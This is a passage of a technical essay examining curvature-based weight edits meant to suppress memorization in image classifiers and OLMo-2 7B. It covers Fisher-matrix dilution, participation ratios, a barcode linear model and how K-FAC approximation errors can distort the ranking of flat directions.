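The classifier, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 weights. According to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), its first layer uses 3 × 3 convolutions, and its layers have 16, 32 or 64 filters. With three color channels and 16 filters, the first layer has 432 weights, so its Fisher matrix is 432 × 432. The largest layers have 36,864 weights each, and each of their Fisher matrices has 1.4 billion entries, which fit on one GPU. The exact Fisher matrix for a single MLP matrix in OLMo-2 7B would have about two million billion entries. Even in ResNet-20, the matrices are exact only within a layer, because Bernstein and colleagues ignore correlations between layers. They say these correlations may contribute meaningfully to memorization.

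Bernstein and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 together with 500 images of Gaussian noise, and another on CIFAR-10 with 10% false labels. Both networks learned to give the memorized images their assigned labels, and they reached test accuracies of 84.3% and 73.4%, respectively. To edit a layer, they kept only the part of its weights that lies along the k eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix with the largest eigenvalues. They left the other layers' weights unchanged but re-estimated the statistics that batch normalization uses to rescale activations.

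With k at about 45, or a tenth of the first layer's directions, the first network kept nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-10 but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. Guessing would get 10%, so a little of the memorized information probably survived. The change to the layer's weights is large, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the change to what the network computes may still be small. They leave that question to future work.

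In the last layer, the edit did not separate photographs from noise images, which fits other researchers' findings about late layers. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly randomized labels and measured how easily each layer's activations could be divided by class. After the network had memorized the false labels, early layers still grouped mislabeled images by their true class, while the last few layers grouped them by the false labels.

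A noise image that the network has learned to classify as a ship therefore probably produces last-layer activations, and so gradients, like those of real ships. Ranking directions by curvature cannot separate examples whose activations and gradients lie along the same directions.

Bernstein and colleagues also repeated the edits with singular vectors of the weights and with a random basis. These are the right controls, given how well singular-value truncation worked on OLMo-2 7B. But they report the results only in a supplementary figure and don't state in the text how much better the Fisher basis performed.

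Another experiment used a transformer with three blocks and a hidden dimension of only 32. The model received sequences of 20 pairs, each a list of five numbers x and an output y, and had to predict y from x. The same rule connects x to y throughout a sequence, so the model can infer it from the earlier pairs. It can also memorize the rules from training, but this doesn't help with new rules.

Keeping only the steepest directions of one layer, the MLP in block 2, improved the transformer's predictions on new rules and worsened them on the training rules. The same edit to any other layer worsened both. General damage to the model would not explain the improvement on new rules, so this is good evidence that the flat directions of the block 2 MLP held memorized rules. But many training sequences can follow the same rule, so a direction that stores a rule isn't specific to one example. If a model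 trains equally on 64 rules, averaging over the training data divides the curvature along a direction used for only one rule by 64, however many sequences the training set contains.

### Which images contribute to a direction

Bernstein and colleagues use a participation ratio to distinguish directions that a few examples use strongly from those that many use weakly, which average curvature can't do. Let cᵢ be the curvature of example i along a direction u, which is uᵀFᵢu, where Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix of that example alone. For n examples, the ratio is

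Ψ = (Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

It equals 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. Multiplying every contribution by the same number leaves it unchanged. In the 1,000-example calculation, three kinds of direction had the same average curvature of 0.009, but their participation ratios are very different:

| Direction | Examples that use it | Average curvature | Participation ratio |
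|---|---|---|---|
| One memorized example | 1 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Rarely needed skill | 9 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Weak feature of every example | 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 |

To compare groups of images, Bernstein and colleagues include only one group's contributions in the numerator. The squaring exaggerates differences between groups. If the noise images contribute three times as much curvature as the photographs along some direction, the ratio for the noise images is nine times the ratio for the photographs.

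In the first layer of the network with noise images, photographs dominated the steepest directions, and the noise images contributed mainly to the flattest ones. Dilution predicts this order, because there were about 100 times as many photographs as noise images. The overall ratio fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest.

A tenfold fall is much too small for the flat directions to be specific to single images. A direction used by only one of about 50,000 images would have a ratio of 0.00002. The first layer also has only 432 directions, too few for each of the 500 noise images to have its own. Dilution here applies to the noise images as a group, about 1% of the data, rather than to each image separately.

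The noise images might also depend on flat directions for a reason unrelated to memorization. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so small patches vary much more in brightness than in fine detail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) reports that for CIFAR-10 patches, the largest variance along any direction is about 1,000 times the smallest. Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions.

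In the first layer, an example's weight curvature contains the product of the input with itself, so these differences also appear in the Fisher matrix. Suppose photographs have a variance that falls from 1,000 along the first direction to 1 along the last, while noise images have a variance of 100 along every direction. Other things being equal, 50,000 photographs then contribute 1,000 times as much curvature as 500 noise images along the first direction and the same amount along the last.

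Keeping the steepest directions would then act like a blur, which preserves most of a photograph but little of a noise image. The network could fail on the noise images even if its deeper layers still stored their labels. One check would be to compute the participation ratios for noise images that the network has never seen. If those images also contributed mainly to the flat directions, the pattern would reflect the type of image rather than memorization.

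### Why false labels look different

The network with false labels avoids this problem, because mislabeled photographs have the same pixel statistics as correctly labeled ones. In this network, mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed to the first layer in a constant proportion across the whole spectrum. If all images contributed equally, the restricted ratio of the mislabeled 10% would be about 1/81 that of the correctly labeled images for every direction.

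If each mislabeled image had a private direction and shared the rest with all the other images, as the simple account holds, the mislabeled images' share of the curvature should instead rise toward the flat end of the spectrum.

The most likely explanation is that the first layer is the wrong place to look. It processes pixels before later layers identify what the image shows, and a cat labeled "dog" has the pixels of an ordinary cat. Stephenson and colleagues found that false labels barely changed the geometry of early layers. They also undid much of the memorization by resetting only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. The resulting network was more than 90% as accurate as the best version from before memorization began.

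The constant proportion is therefore evidence against private directions in the first layer, where 5,000 mislabeled images couldn't have had them anyway. It is only weak evidence about later layers. A better test of the simple account would be to compute the same participation ratios in the layers where the false labels first affect how the network groups images.

### Deleting the directions of a single image

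Bernstein and colleagues removed the steepest Fisher directions of a single image and also tested the network on that image. With ten classes, one image can have at most nine such directions, and removing all nine removes, to first order, everything its predictions are sensitive to. The edit uses the directions but not the amount of curvature along them, so it works even if the network is so certain about an image that the curvature is close to zero. We therefore can't use it to tell whether the loss on that image is sharp.

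After an image's own directions were removed, the network still gave the label it had learned more often for photographs than for noise images, and the gap grew as more directions were removed. It also kept the learned label more often for correctly labeled photographs than for mislabeled ones. After the removal, it gave mislabeled images their true labels more often than the false labels it had learned, though how often it did so didn't rise steadily with the number of directions removed.

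So the network seems to have several ways of recognizing an ordinary photograph but depends on a few directions for a memorized label. Part of the difference could come from smaller margins on memorized images, which would make their labels easier to change.

The effect on other images shows how much their directions overlap. The table gives accuracy after up to nine directions are removed. For mislabeled images, accuracy means agreement with the false label.

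| Image whose directions were removed | Images tested | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | New photographs | 84.3% | 83.9% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Photograph | Noise images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Noise image | New photographs | 84.3% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Noise image | Noise images | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 75.6% |
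| Correctly labeled photograph | New photographs | 73.4% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Correctly labeled photograph | Mislabeled images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Mislabeled photograph | New photographs | 73.4% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 72.4% |
| Mislabeled photograph | Mislabeled images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The directions that noise images share with one another hardly affect accuracy on photographs. Removing a noise image's nine directions left accuracy on the training photographs at 100.0%.

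Removing a mislabeled image's directions harmed the other mislabeled images no more than removing a correctly labeled image's directions did. Removing a correctly labeled image's nine directions lowered accuracy on training images of the same class to 99.1%. For a mislabeled image, accuracy fell only to 99.7% on its assigned class and 99.8% on its true class. These differences are small, but we would expect them if false labels depend on directions that few other images depend on.

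This is consistent with the constant proportion in the first layer. A group of images can contribute a proportionate share of curvature to every direction even if each image's label depends on its own combination of directions.

### Averaging over clean data or all data

For the network with false labels, Bernstein and colleagues computed each layer's Fisher matrix twice, once using only correctly labeled images and once using a sample of the full training set, including false labels. With the clean images, keeping the steepest directions separated general performance from memorized labels more clearly. With the full data, the separation across the whole network weakened or disappeared, because of particular layers rather than a gradual weakening in all of them.

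The two matrices differ in a simple way. If 10% of the images have false labels, then

F(all) = 0.9 F(clean) + 0.1 F(mislabeled)

A direction that only mislabeled images use has no curvature in the clean matrix. In the full matrix, it has a tenth of its average curvature on the mislabeled images. In the 1,000-example calculation, leaving out the 100 memorized examples lowers the curvature along each private direction from 0.009 to 0. The curvature along the direction for a skill that nine of the remaining 900 examples need rises from 0.009 to 0.01. The clean average can therefore separate a rare skill from a memorized example even when both have the same curvature in the full average.

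Saturation could make the difference larger. If the network is less certain about mislabeled images than about ordinary ones, private and shared directions can have nearly equal average curvature, as in the earlier calculation. Including the mislabeled images in the average could then spoil the ranking, and leaving them out would restore it. Bernstein and colleagues don't report how certain their network was about each group, so this is a guess.

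The result with clean images supports a weaker claim than the one Merullo and colleagues make. It shows that the network can do without the directions that clean images don't use, and that its false labels depend on some of those directions. It doesn't show that averaging makes memorized directions flat, because the memorized examples weren't in the average. Computing the clean matrix also requires knowing in advance which labels are false.

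### Dilution and absence

The same question arises for the language-model edit. Merullo and colleagues sampled about 20 million tokens, in roughly 39,000 sequences of 512 tokens each. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that OLMo-2 7B trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, 3.90 trillion of them in the main pretraining stage. The sample is therefore about 1/200,000 of the training data.

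If the sample was drawn evenly from those data, a passage that occurred once in training had about one chance in 200,000 of being in it. Merullo and colleagues tested their edit on 500 memorized passages from Dolma. Even if each passage occurred 1,000 times, we would expect the sample to contain only two or three copies across all 500. Part of the sample came from Dolmino, a smaller mixture that the model saw late in training, so text in that mixture had a higher chance of being included. But Dolmino has about 840 billion tokens, so even if the whole sample had come from it, a single occurrence would have had only about one chance in 42,000.

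Most of the memorized passages were therefore probably absent from the average. When a passage is absent, the directions it uses get their curvature only from other text, whereas Merullo and colleagues' explanation concerns examples that the average includes.

The distinction hardly matters for the top of the ranking, because adding a memorized passage to the sample would change the order only further down. Even if all 48 recited tokens in the passage used one private direction, that direction's gradients would have to be about 65 times as long as those of a mechanism serving 1% of the tokens to outrank it.

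If a memorized passage is absent from the sample used to compute the matrices, its own curvature can't affect the ranking. The success of the edit therefore doesn't test the premise that individual memorized examples are sharply curved. It supports the simpler idea that recitation relies on directions that a small sample of general text hardly uses. Recomputing the matrices with the memorized passages added to the sample would show how much the result depends on their absence. If the edit then removed nearly the same components, dilution alone would be enough to keep memorized directions flat.

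The vision transformer is an intermediate case. Merullo and colleagues averaged over 10,000 ImageNet training images, less than 1% of the total. If they chose the images at random, about 1,000 had false labels. Any direction that mislabeled images have in common would have shown up in the average, but a direction specific to one mislabeled image almost never would. The edit still removed most of the false labels, so it can't have depended on each mislabeled image being in the sample.

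Of these experiments, only the ones on ResNet-20 can observe dilution directly, because a participation ratio covers images that are in the average.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues' linear model, mentioned earlier for its threshold on weak features, also shows how deleting flat directions can remove memorized label noise. Each example has r useful features and d "barcode" features. The j-th useful feature is +μⱼ or −μⱼ, and its sign determines the j-th of the r numbers in the label, which is +aⱼ or −aⱼ. The barcode features are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. They carry no information about the label, but their combination is different for every example, so the model can use them to identify individual examples.

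Before training, each number in a label flips its sign with probability ρⱼ. On average this multiplies it by 1 − 2ρⱼ, and it also adds random noise ξ with variance 4ρⱼ(1 − ρⱼ)aⱼ². The model then fits the corrupted labels by least squares. Because the number of examples is limited, the barcodes correlate slightly with the noise by chance, and the model puts weight on them to fit it. That weight is the memorized part, and it adds only error on new examples because their barcodes are unrelated to the training noise.

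After training, we can set the weights on the barcode features to zero. If the model has more than r + d + 1 examples, this reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labeled examples by

ΔR = Tr(Σ_ξ) · d/(n − r − d − 1)

where Tr(Σ_ξ) is the total variance of the label noise and n is the number of training examples.

Suppose there are ten useful features, 250 barcode features and 1,010 examples. Suppose also that every aⱼ is 1 and 10% of the signs flip. Each of the ten numbers in the label has a noise variance of 0.36, for a total of 3.6. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 10. Deleting the barcode weights reduces the trained model's error by 3.6 × 250/749, or about 1.2, from about 1.65 to 0.45. Most of the remaining error is due to shrinkage, since the model has learned to predict 0.8 where the true label is 1, and deleting the barcode weights can't correct that.

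The benefit grows quickly with the number of barcode features. It would be 3.6 with 500 features and about 33 with 900. It shrinks with more data, because chance correlations become weaker. With 10,010 examples and 250 barcode features, it would be only 0.09.

For squared error, the curvature along a direction in this model is the variance of the features along it. If every μⱼ² is well above 1, the barcode directions are therefore flatter than the useful ones, and an edit that ranks directions by curvature would delete the barcodes. But the experimenter must estimate the variances from the n examples. Although each barcode feature has a true variance of 1, the estimates along different barcode directions range from about 0.25 to 2.25 when there are 1,010 training examples. A useful feature stands out from this range only if its variance μⱼ² exceeds the threshold given earlier, 1 + √(d/(n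 − r)), which is 1.5 here. Below that threshold, no cutoff can keep the useful feature and delete the barcodes. With 100,010 examples, the threshold would fall to 1.05.

Whether deleting flat directions helps then depends on how much noise the labels contain. Suppose one of the ten useful features is below the threshold, so the edit deletes it along with the barcodes. If 10% of the signs flip, the error on that feature's part of the label rises from 0.04 to 1, an increase of 0.96. Deleting the barcodes reduces the error by about 1.2, so the edit still helps. If only 1% of the signs flip, deleting the barcodes reduces the error by about 0.13 and deleting the feature adds about 1.0, so the edit does more harm than good. In their simulations, Bernstein and colleagues also find that keeping every direction is best when few labels are flipped, but keeping only some of them is best when more are.

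If the edit stops partway, it gains most from the flattest barcode directions. The model needs a large weight to fit a given amount of noise along a direction where the training examples vary little, and new examples usually vary more along that direction than the training examples do. The error from a barcode direction is inversely proportional to its estimated variance, so a direction with an estimated variance of 0.25 adds nine times as much error as one with 2.25.

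The model suggests another reason why mislabeled images contributed in constant proportion. Its labels flip independently of the features, so examples with flipped labels have the same features as the rest and contribute their proportional share of curvature to every direction, steep or flat. The memorized noise is still in the flat directions, because the weights that fit it lie along them. Participation ratios can therefore miss this kind of memorization, since they measure which examples are sensitive to a direction and not what the weights along it do.

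The barcode model differs from the networks it is meant to explain in two respects. It has fewer features than examples, and it therefore can't fit all the corrupted labels. In the example above it absorbs only about a quarter of the label noise, whereas ResNet-20 fitted every false label. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the limit on features applies only to barcode features in a local linear description, not to the number of weights in the network.

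The other difference is that averaging over more examples doesn't dilute the curvature of the barcode directions, because every example uses every barcode feature. These directions are flat because the model gives them less variance than the useful features. The formula therefore explains why deleting flat directions can remove memorized noise, but their flatness is an assumption.

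## What the Kronecker-factored approximation changes

Exact Fisher matrices are practical to compute only for small networks, so Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to rank the directions in OLMo-2 7B by curvature. K-FAC assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients backpropagated to it. If a rare activation always occurs with a particular gradient, this assumption can move a direction from near the top of the ranking to the bottom.

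### Deriving K-FAC for one layer

A layer with weight matrix W turns an activation vector a into z = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, for a label sampled from the model's predicted distribution. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount δ changes zᵢ by aⱼδ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient with respect to the whole matrix is therefore gaᵀ.

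The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average outer product of these gradients. If we stack the rows of gaᵀ into one long vector, the block and its approximation are

exact: F = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ]

K-FAC: F ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A

K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is correct if a and g are independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while G and A have a million each.

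Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced the method in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. Their algorithm uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, and the inverse of G ⊗ A is G⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹, so only the two smaller factors need to be inverted. They call the independence assumption a major approximation and doubt that it would be exact under any realistic conditions.

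*Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that the Kronecker-factored approximation is exact for deep linear networks, an unrealistic case. With squared error, a label drawn from the model differs from the prediction by random noise that doesn't depend on the input. A linear network sends this noise back through fixed matrices, so the gradient at a layer's output, g, is independent of the layer's input, a. In a ReLU network, the network's input determines which units are active, so it affects both a and g.

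The consequences for the ranking are easiest to see along a single direction uvᵀ, where u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ. The curvature along it is

exact: E[(u·g)²(v·a)²]

K-FAC: E[(u·g)²] E[(v·a)²] = λμ

The difference is the covariance of the two squares. K-FAC's value is too low if large activations along v tend to come with large gradients along u, and too high if they tend to come with small ones. K-FAC also ranks the activation directions in the same order for every u, because multiplying all the μ's by the same λ doesn't change their order. In a real layer, however, one output direction may depend mostly on v₁ and another mostly on v₂.

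Martens and Grosse express the approximation error in terms of cumulants, statistics that extend the mean and variance to higher orders. The error comes entirely from cumulants of order three and above, which are zero for Gaussian variables. An activation that is usually zero and occasionally large is far from Gaussian, so we should expect the approximation to be poor for rare content.

### Layers, token positions and labels

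K-FAC usually also treats each layer separately. Martens and Grosse justify this for the inverse of the Fisher matrix, whose entries in their test network were small outside the blocks for single and neighboring layers. Merullo and colleagues use the Fisher matrix itself, which Martens and Grosse found doesn't have this structure.

Ignoring the links between layers doesn't affect the curvature along a direction within one weight matrix, but it can affect the curvature calculated for an edit that changes six matrices at once. Suppose two changes, in different layers, each shift an output by 1. If we ignore the link between the layers, we add the squared effects and get 2. The squared effect of making both changes is actually 4 if the shifts have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs.

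The same arithmetic applies to token positions. In a transformer, every token of a sequence passes through the same weight matrix, and later attention layers carry information between positions, so the gradient of one token's loss is a sum of terms gaᵀ from several positions. Merullo and colleagues treat each position as a separate example, which leaves out the products between terms from different positions.

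For the vision transformer, they collected activations and gradients only at the CLS token, a special token whose final activations the classifier reads. This should lose nothing in the last layer, because the other positions no longer affect the classification. But they also edited the first layer, where the same weights process every image patch, and the ranking ignores how the network uses those weights on the patches.

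Their description of the labels is slightly ambiguous. When describing how they collected the statistics, they mention "next-token cross-entropy", which could mean that they used the actual next tokens. But elsewhere in the paper, they state that they sampled labels from the model's predictions instead of using the true ones. Goodfire's explainer says that the method needs only unlabeled data, but this doesn't settle the question because a language model's true labels are the next tokens, which unlabeled text already contains. The explicit statement about sampling is the better guide to what they intended, and the released code would show which labels they used for the published results.

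Using the actual tokens as labels, instead of sampled ones, would turn G into the empirical Fisher version, in which tokens the model predicts well count for much less. The documentation for curvlinops, a library for curvature matrices, lists sampled and actual labels as separate options.

### When a rare activation goes with a particular gradient

Suppose 99% of examples have activation e₁ and gradient f₁, and the other 1%, which are memorized, have activation e₂ and gradient f₂. All four vectors have length 1, e₁ is orthogonal to e₂, and f₁ is orthogonal to f₂. The sign of a gradient varies with the label drawn, but this doesn't affect its square. Both A and G then have eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.01.

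| Direction | Examples that use it | Exact curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ with e₁ | 99% | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| f₂ with e₂ | 1% (memorized) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| f₁ with e₂ | None | 0 | 0.0099 |
| f₂ with e₁ | None | 0 | 0.0099 |

K-FAC underestimates the curvature of the memorized direction by a factor of 100, which moves it from second place to last, behind two directions that no example uses. An edit that keeps 99.5% of the curvature mass would preserve the memorized direction under the exact ranking, but under K-FAC's ranking it would delete that direction and preserve the two unused ones.

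In effect, K-FAC dilutes the curvature twice. If a fraction q of the examples uses such a pair, the exact curvature is proportional to q and K-FAC's value is proportional to q². If one example in 1,000 uses the pair, averaging divides that example's curvature by 1,000, while K-FAC divides it by a million. The same happens to a general skill that few examples need, so the distortion depends on rarity rather than memorization.

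The extra dilution occurs only if the activation and the gradient are both rare. If the memorized examples had activation e₂ but the common gradient f₁, every example would have the same gradient, so K-FAC would give the correct curvature of 0.01.

Saturation can reverse the error. Suppose the memorized examples have activation e₂ and a gradient along f₁ of length only 0.1, because the network is nearly certain of their labels. The exact curvature along f₁ with e₂ is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. K-FAC gives 0.0099, a 99-fold overestimate, because it combines the memorized examples' activations with the other examples' gradients. A model is probably also very certain when it recites text, so K-FAC could rank the directions used for recitation too high rather than too low.

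### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed a correction called EK-FAC. It keeps K-FAC's directions but replaces each product λᵢμⱼ with the measured average

sᵢⱼ = E[(uᵢ·g)²(vⱼ·a)²]

This is the exact curvature along that direction. In the two-group example, EK-FAC gives 0.99, 0.01, 0 and 0, so the memorized direction ranks second again.

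The correction requires a second pass over the data, because it needs the eigenvectors first. With pooled tokens, each token adds the product of its squared projections to a table with one entry for each pair of eigenvectors. The table is only as large as the weight matrix, so the method is practical for a model like OLMo-2 7B.

George and colleagues prove that, for K-FAC's directions, these values minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of the approximate and exact matrices. EK-FAC is therefore never worse than K-FAC by this measure. But the measure gives most weight to large entries, so a small total error doesn't guarantee that the flattest directions are right.

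EK-FAC corrects the curvature values along its directions, but not the directions themselves. Suppose that half the examples have activation e₁ and gradient f₁, and the other half have e₂ and f₂. A and G then each have two equal eigenvalues, so any two orthogonal vectors can serve as eigenvectors. If the computation happens to return (e₁ ± e₂)/√2 and (f₁ ± f₂)/√2, every corrected value is 0.25, whereas the exact matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and two of 0. Each of EK-FAC's four directions mixes the two groups, so deleting any of them affects both.

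Memorized examples are prone to this problem because they are about equally rare. In a set of 1,000 examples, 900 might share one activation and one gradient, while each of the other 100 has its own activation and gradient directions. If all lengths are 1, the exact curvature along each memorized example's direction is 0.001. But the 100 memorized activation directions have equal eigenvalues in A, as do the 100 gradient directions in G, so K-FAC may return arbitrary mixtures of them. If it does, EK-FAC spreads the memorized curvature over 10,000 pairs of mixtures, for an average of 0.00001 each. This is 100 times too low, though K-FAC's own value is ten times lower still.

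In real data the eigenvalues would be close but not equal, and sampling noise would determine how the directions mix. EK-FAC's directions are reliable when the eigenvalues of A and G are well separated and each exact eigenvector pairs one activation direction with one gradient direction. Both conditions are more likely to hold at the top of the spectrum than at the bottom.

### Tests of the approximations against one another

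Most comparisons of these matrices come from research on influence functions, which use the inverse of the curvature matrix to estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact Hessian with K-FAC in four steps and measures the error each step adds. Its experiments use small tanh networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels.

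To measure the error of an approximation to the Hessian, the researchers multiplied training gradients by the approximation's inverse and then by the exact Hessian. A perfect approximation would return the original gradients. The table gives the share of K-FAC's total error that comes from each step of the approximation.

| Layers | Units per layer | Epochs | Gauss-Newton for Hessian | Separate layers | K-FAC's directions | K-FAC's eigenvalues |
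|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 3.5% | 6.7% | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.2% | 9.2% | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 0.1% | 6.6% | 28.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 1.3% | 19.9% | 9.1% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 3.8% | 21.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 9.2% | 19.9% | 26.2% | 44.8% |

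In six of the eight settings, the largest share of the error came from the last step, which replaces EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues with K-FAC's products. In the networks trained for 1,000 epochs, however, K-FAC's directions contributed more error than its eigenvalues, so EK-FAC would remove less than half of the total. This exception is important because networks that memorize have usually trained for a long time. K-FAC's directions also matched the exact ones less well in deeper networks.

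Hong and colleagues then tested the influence scores themselves by training 5,000 networks per setting on random halves of the data and checking how well the scores predicted the results. More accurate matrices generally gave better predictions, with the Hessian best, followed by Gauss-Newton, Gauss-Newton with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. But a step's share of the error did not reliably indicate how much it affected the predictions. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 3.5% of the error but about 72% of the loss in predictive accuracy.

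Evidence from language models is less favorable to the correction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. They used K-FAC without corrected eigenvalues because, in their experience, the correction didn't clearly improve the scores. But they also compressed the gradients into fewer dimensions, which may have obscured the difference between the two methods.

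Neither study tests whether the approximation orders the directions correctly, which matters most for the edit. An influence score sums contributions from many directions, so errors in individual eigenvalues can partly cancel. The edit keeps or deletes each component according to its rank, so an error that moves a component across the cutoff changes the result.

The approximate and exact spectra can also match closely even when individual directions change rank substantially. One of Hong and colleagues' measures sorts each set of eigenvalues from largest to smallest and compares the two lists, with 1 meaning a perfect match. K-FAC would score 0.986 on the two-group example, even though it moves the memorized direction from second place to last.

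### Errors in the smallest eigenvalues

The smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to compute accurately. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can shift an eigenvalue by roughly a ten-millionth of the largest one. If the largest eigenvalue of A is 1, a computed value of 0.00000003 may really be zero.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, but say that this doesn't affect the edit. This is reasonable for rounding errors, because the edit deletes every component below its cutoff, regardless of their order. Rounding could matter more for their comparison of how strongly memorized and ordinary text activate the flattest half of the components. If rounding errors dominate more than half of the spectrum, they partly determine which components belong to that half.

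Influence functions are much more sensitive because they divide by the eigenvalues. Hong and colleagues therefore ignored all eigenvalues below 0.0001, and didn't test other cutoffs. They also compared K-FAC's directions with the exact ones only for the largest 20% of eigenvalues, so their results provide little evidence about the flattest directions.

Sampling adds a further error. It is probably small for A and G in the language model, where Merullo and colleagues used 20 million tokens, but not in the vision transformer, where they estimated A from 10,000 images. One of the matrices they edited in each layer of the vision transformer receives 3,072 activations. Even if those activations were independent and all had a true variance of 1, the estimated eigenvalues of A would range from about 0.2 to 2.4.

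EK-FAC needs more data than K-FAC because it estimates a separate value for every pair of eigenvectors. If only four tokens in the sample use a direction, another sample of the same size might contain two or six such tokens. K-FAC estimates one eigenvalue for each row and column of the weight matrix, so its values are more stable, although they may be wrong. Replacing K-FAC's products with corrected values could therefore make the bottom of the ranking noisier.

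### What the distortion could explain

If a memorized passage is in the sample, K-FAC could make its directions look much flatter than they are. But most of the passages that OLMo-2 7B stopped reciting were probably not in the sample. If no sampled text uses a direction, its exact curvature is already zero, so K-FAC can only overestimate it. K-FAC's extra dilution of a passage's own curvature therefore can't explain why the edit suppressed these passages. K-FAC could still have ranked their directions too low if other sampled text used the same rare pairs of activation and gradient.

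*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* used exact Fisher matrices for single layers, so the independence assumption also doesn't explain the separation it found. Memorizing the training rules had lowered the small transformer's performance on new rules, and deleting the flat directions of one MLP reversed about half of that drop. Flat directions found without K-FAC can therefore hold memorized content, at least in small networks. It is unknown whether exact curvature would separate recitation from general ability equally well in a large language model.

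K-FAC's errors may matter more for the side effects of the edit. Recalling a fact probably pairs an unusual activation with an unusual gradient, a combination that K-FAC dilutes twice. After the edit, accuracy on company–CEO pairs, one of the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Ordinary dilution also predicts more damage to rare facts, so this pattern doesn't show that K-FAC made the damage worse. Errors in the ranking may also partly explain why the edit had no clear overall advantage over singular-value truncation on the 7B model.

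A direct test would repeat the language-model edit with corrected eigenvalues:

1. Compute A, G and their eigenvectors for the same matrices in layers 23 to 25, from the same 20 million tokens.
2. Make a second pass over the tokens to measure sᵢⱼ for every pair of eigenvectors.
3. Produce one edited model by ranking the components by λᵢμⱼ, and another by ranking them by sᵢⱼ.
4. Adjust the cutoffs until both models have the same perplexity on general text, since 60% of the curvature mass may mean very different numbers of components in the two rankings.
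5. Compare how much memorized text, factual recall and arithmetic survive in each model.

If both edits suppressed recitation equally, the method's success would not depend on the error in K-FAC's eigenvalues. If the corrected edit also preserved more facts and arithmetic, some of the original edit's damage to them would come from K-FAC. If the corrected edit instead left much more recitation intact, the original result would depend partly on the eigenvalue error. Because Merullo and colleagues chose the layers using K-FAC, a fair comparison would also repeat the layer search with the corrected ranking.

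Repeating the test with the memorized passages in the sample would show the effect of double dilution, which occurs only when they are present. Replacing G with the identity matrix, which curvlinops supports, would rank the components by activations alone and show whether the gradients contribute anything. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* plans to compare two rankings, but both use K-FAC's products.

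Even this test would use K-FAC's directions, which can be wrong in ways that EK-FAC can't repair. Checking those directions requires exact matrices, but a small language model would be enough for the check. The exact Fisher matrix for a 128 × 512 weight matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, only three times as many as the largest one computed for ResNet-20.

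## Text repeated many times in training

Language models mostly recite text that occurred many times in their training data, which is a problem for the dilution argument. Each copy of a repeated passage adds to the average curvature, so the model should store text repeated often enough in steep directions. Deleting the flattest directions should then leave that text intact. Yet when Merullo and colleagues made this edit to OLMo-2 7B, it stopped most recitation.

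### How repetition affects recitation

In 2022, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* measured the effect of repetition in GPT-Neo models, using text from their training corpus, the Pile. It grouped sequences by how often they occurred, from 2 to about 900 times, with 1,000 sequences in each group. Each doubling of the count added about the same number of percentage points to the share of sequences whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly. The models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so few of the sequences were simply easy to guess.

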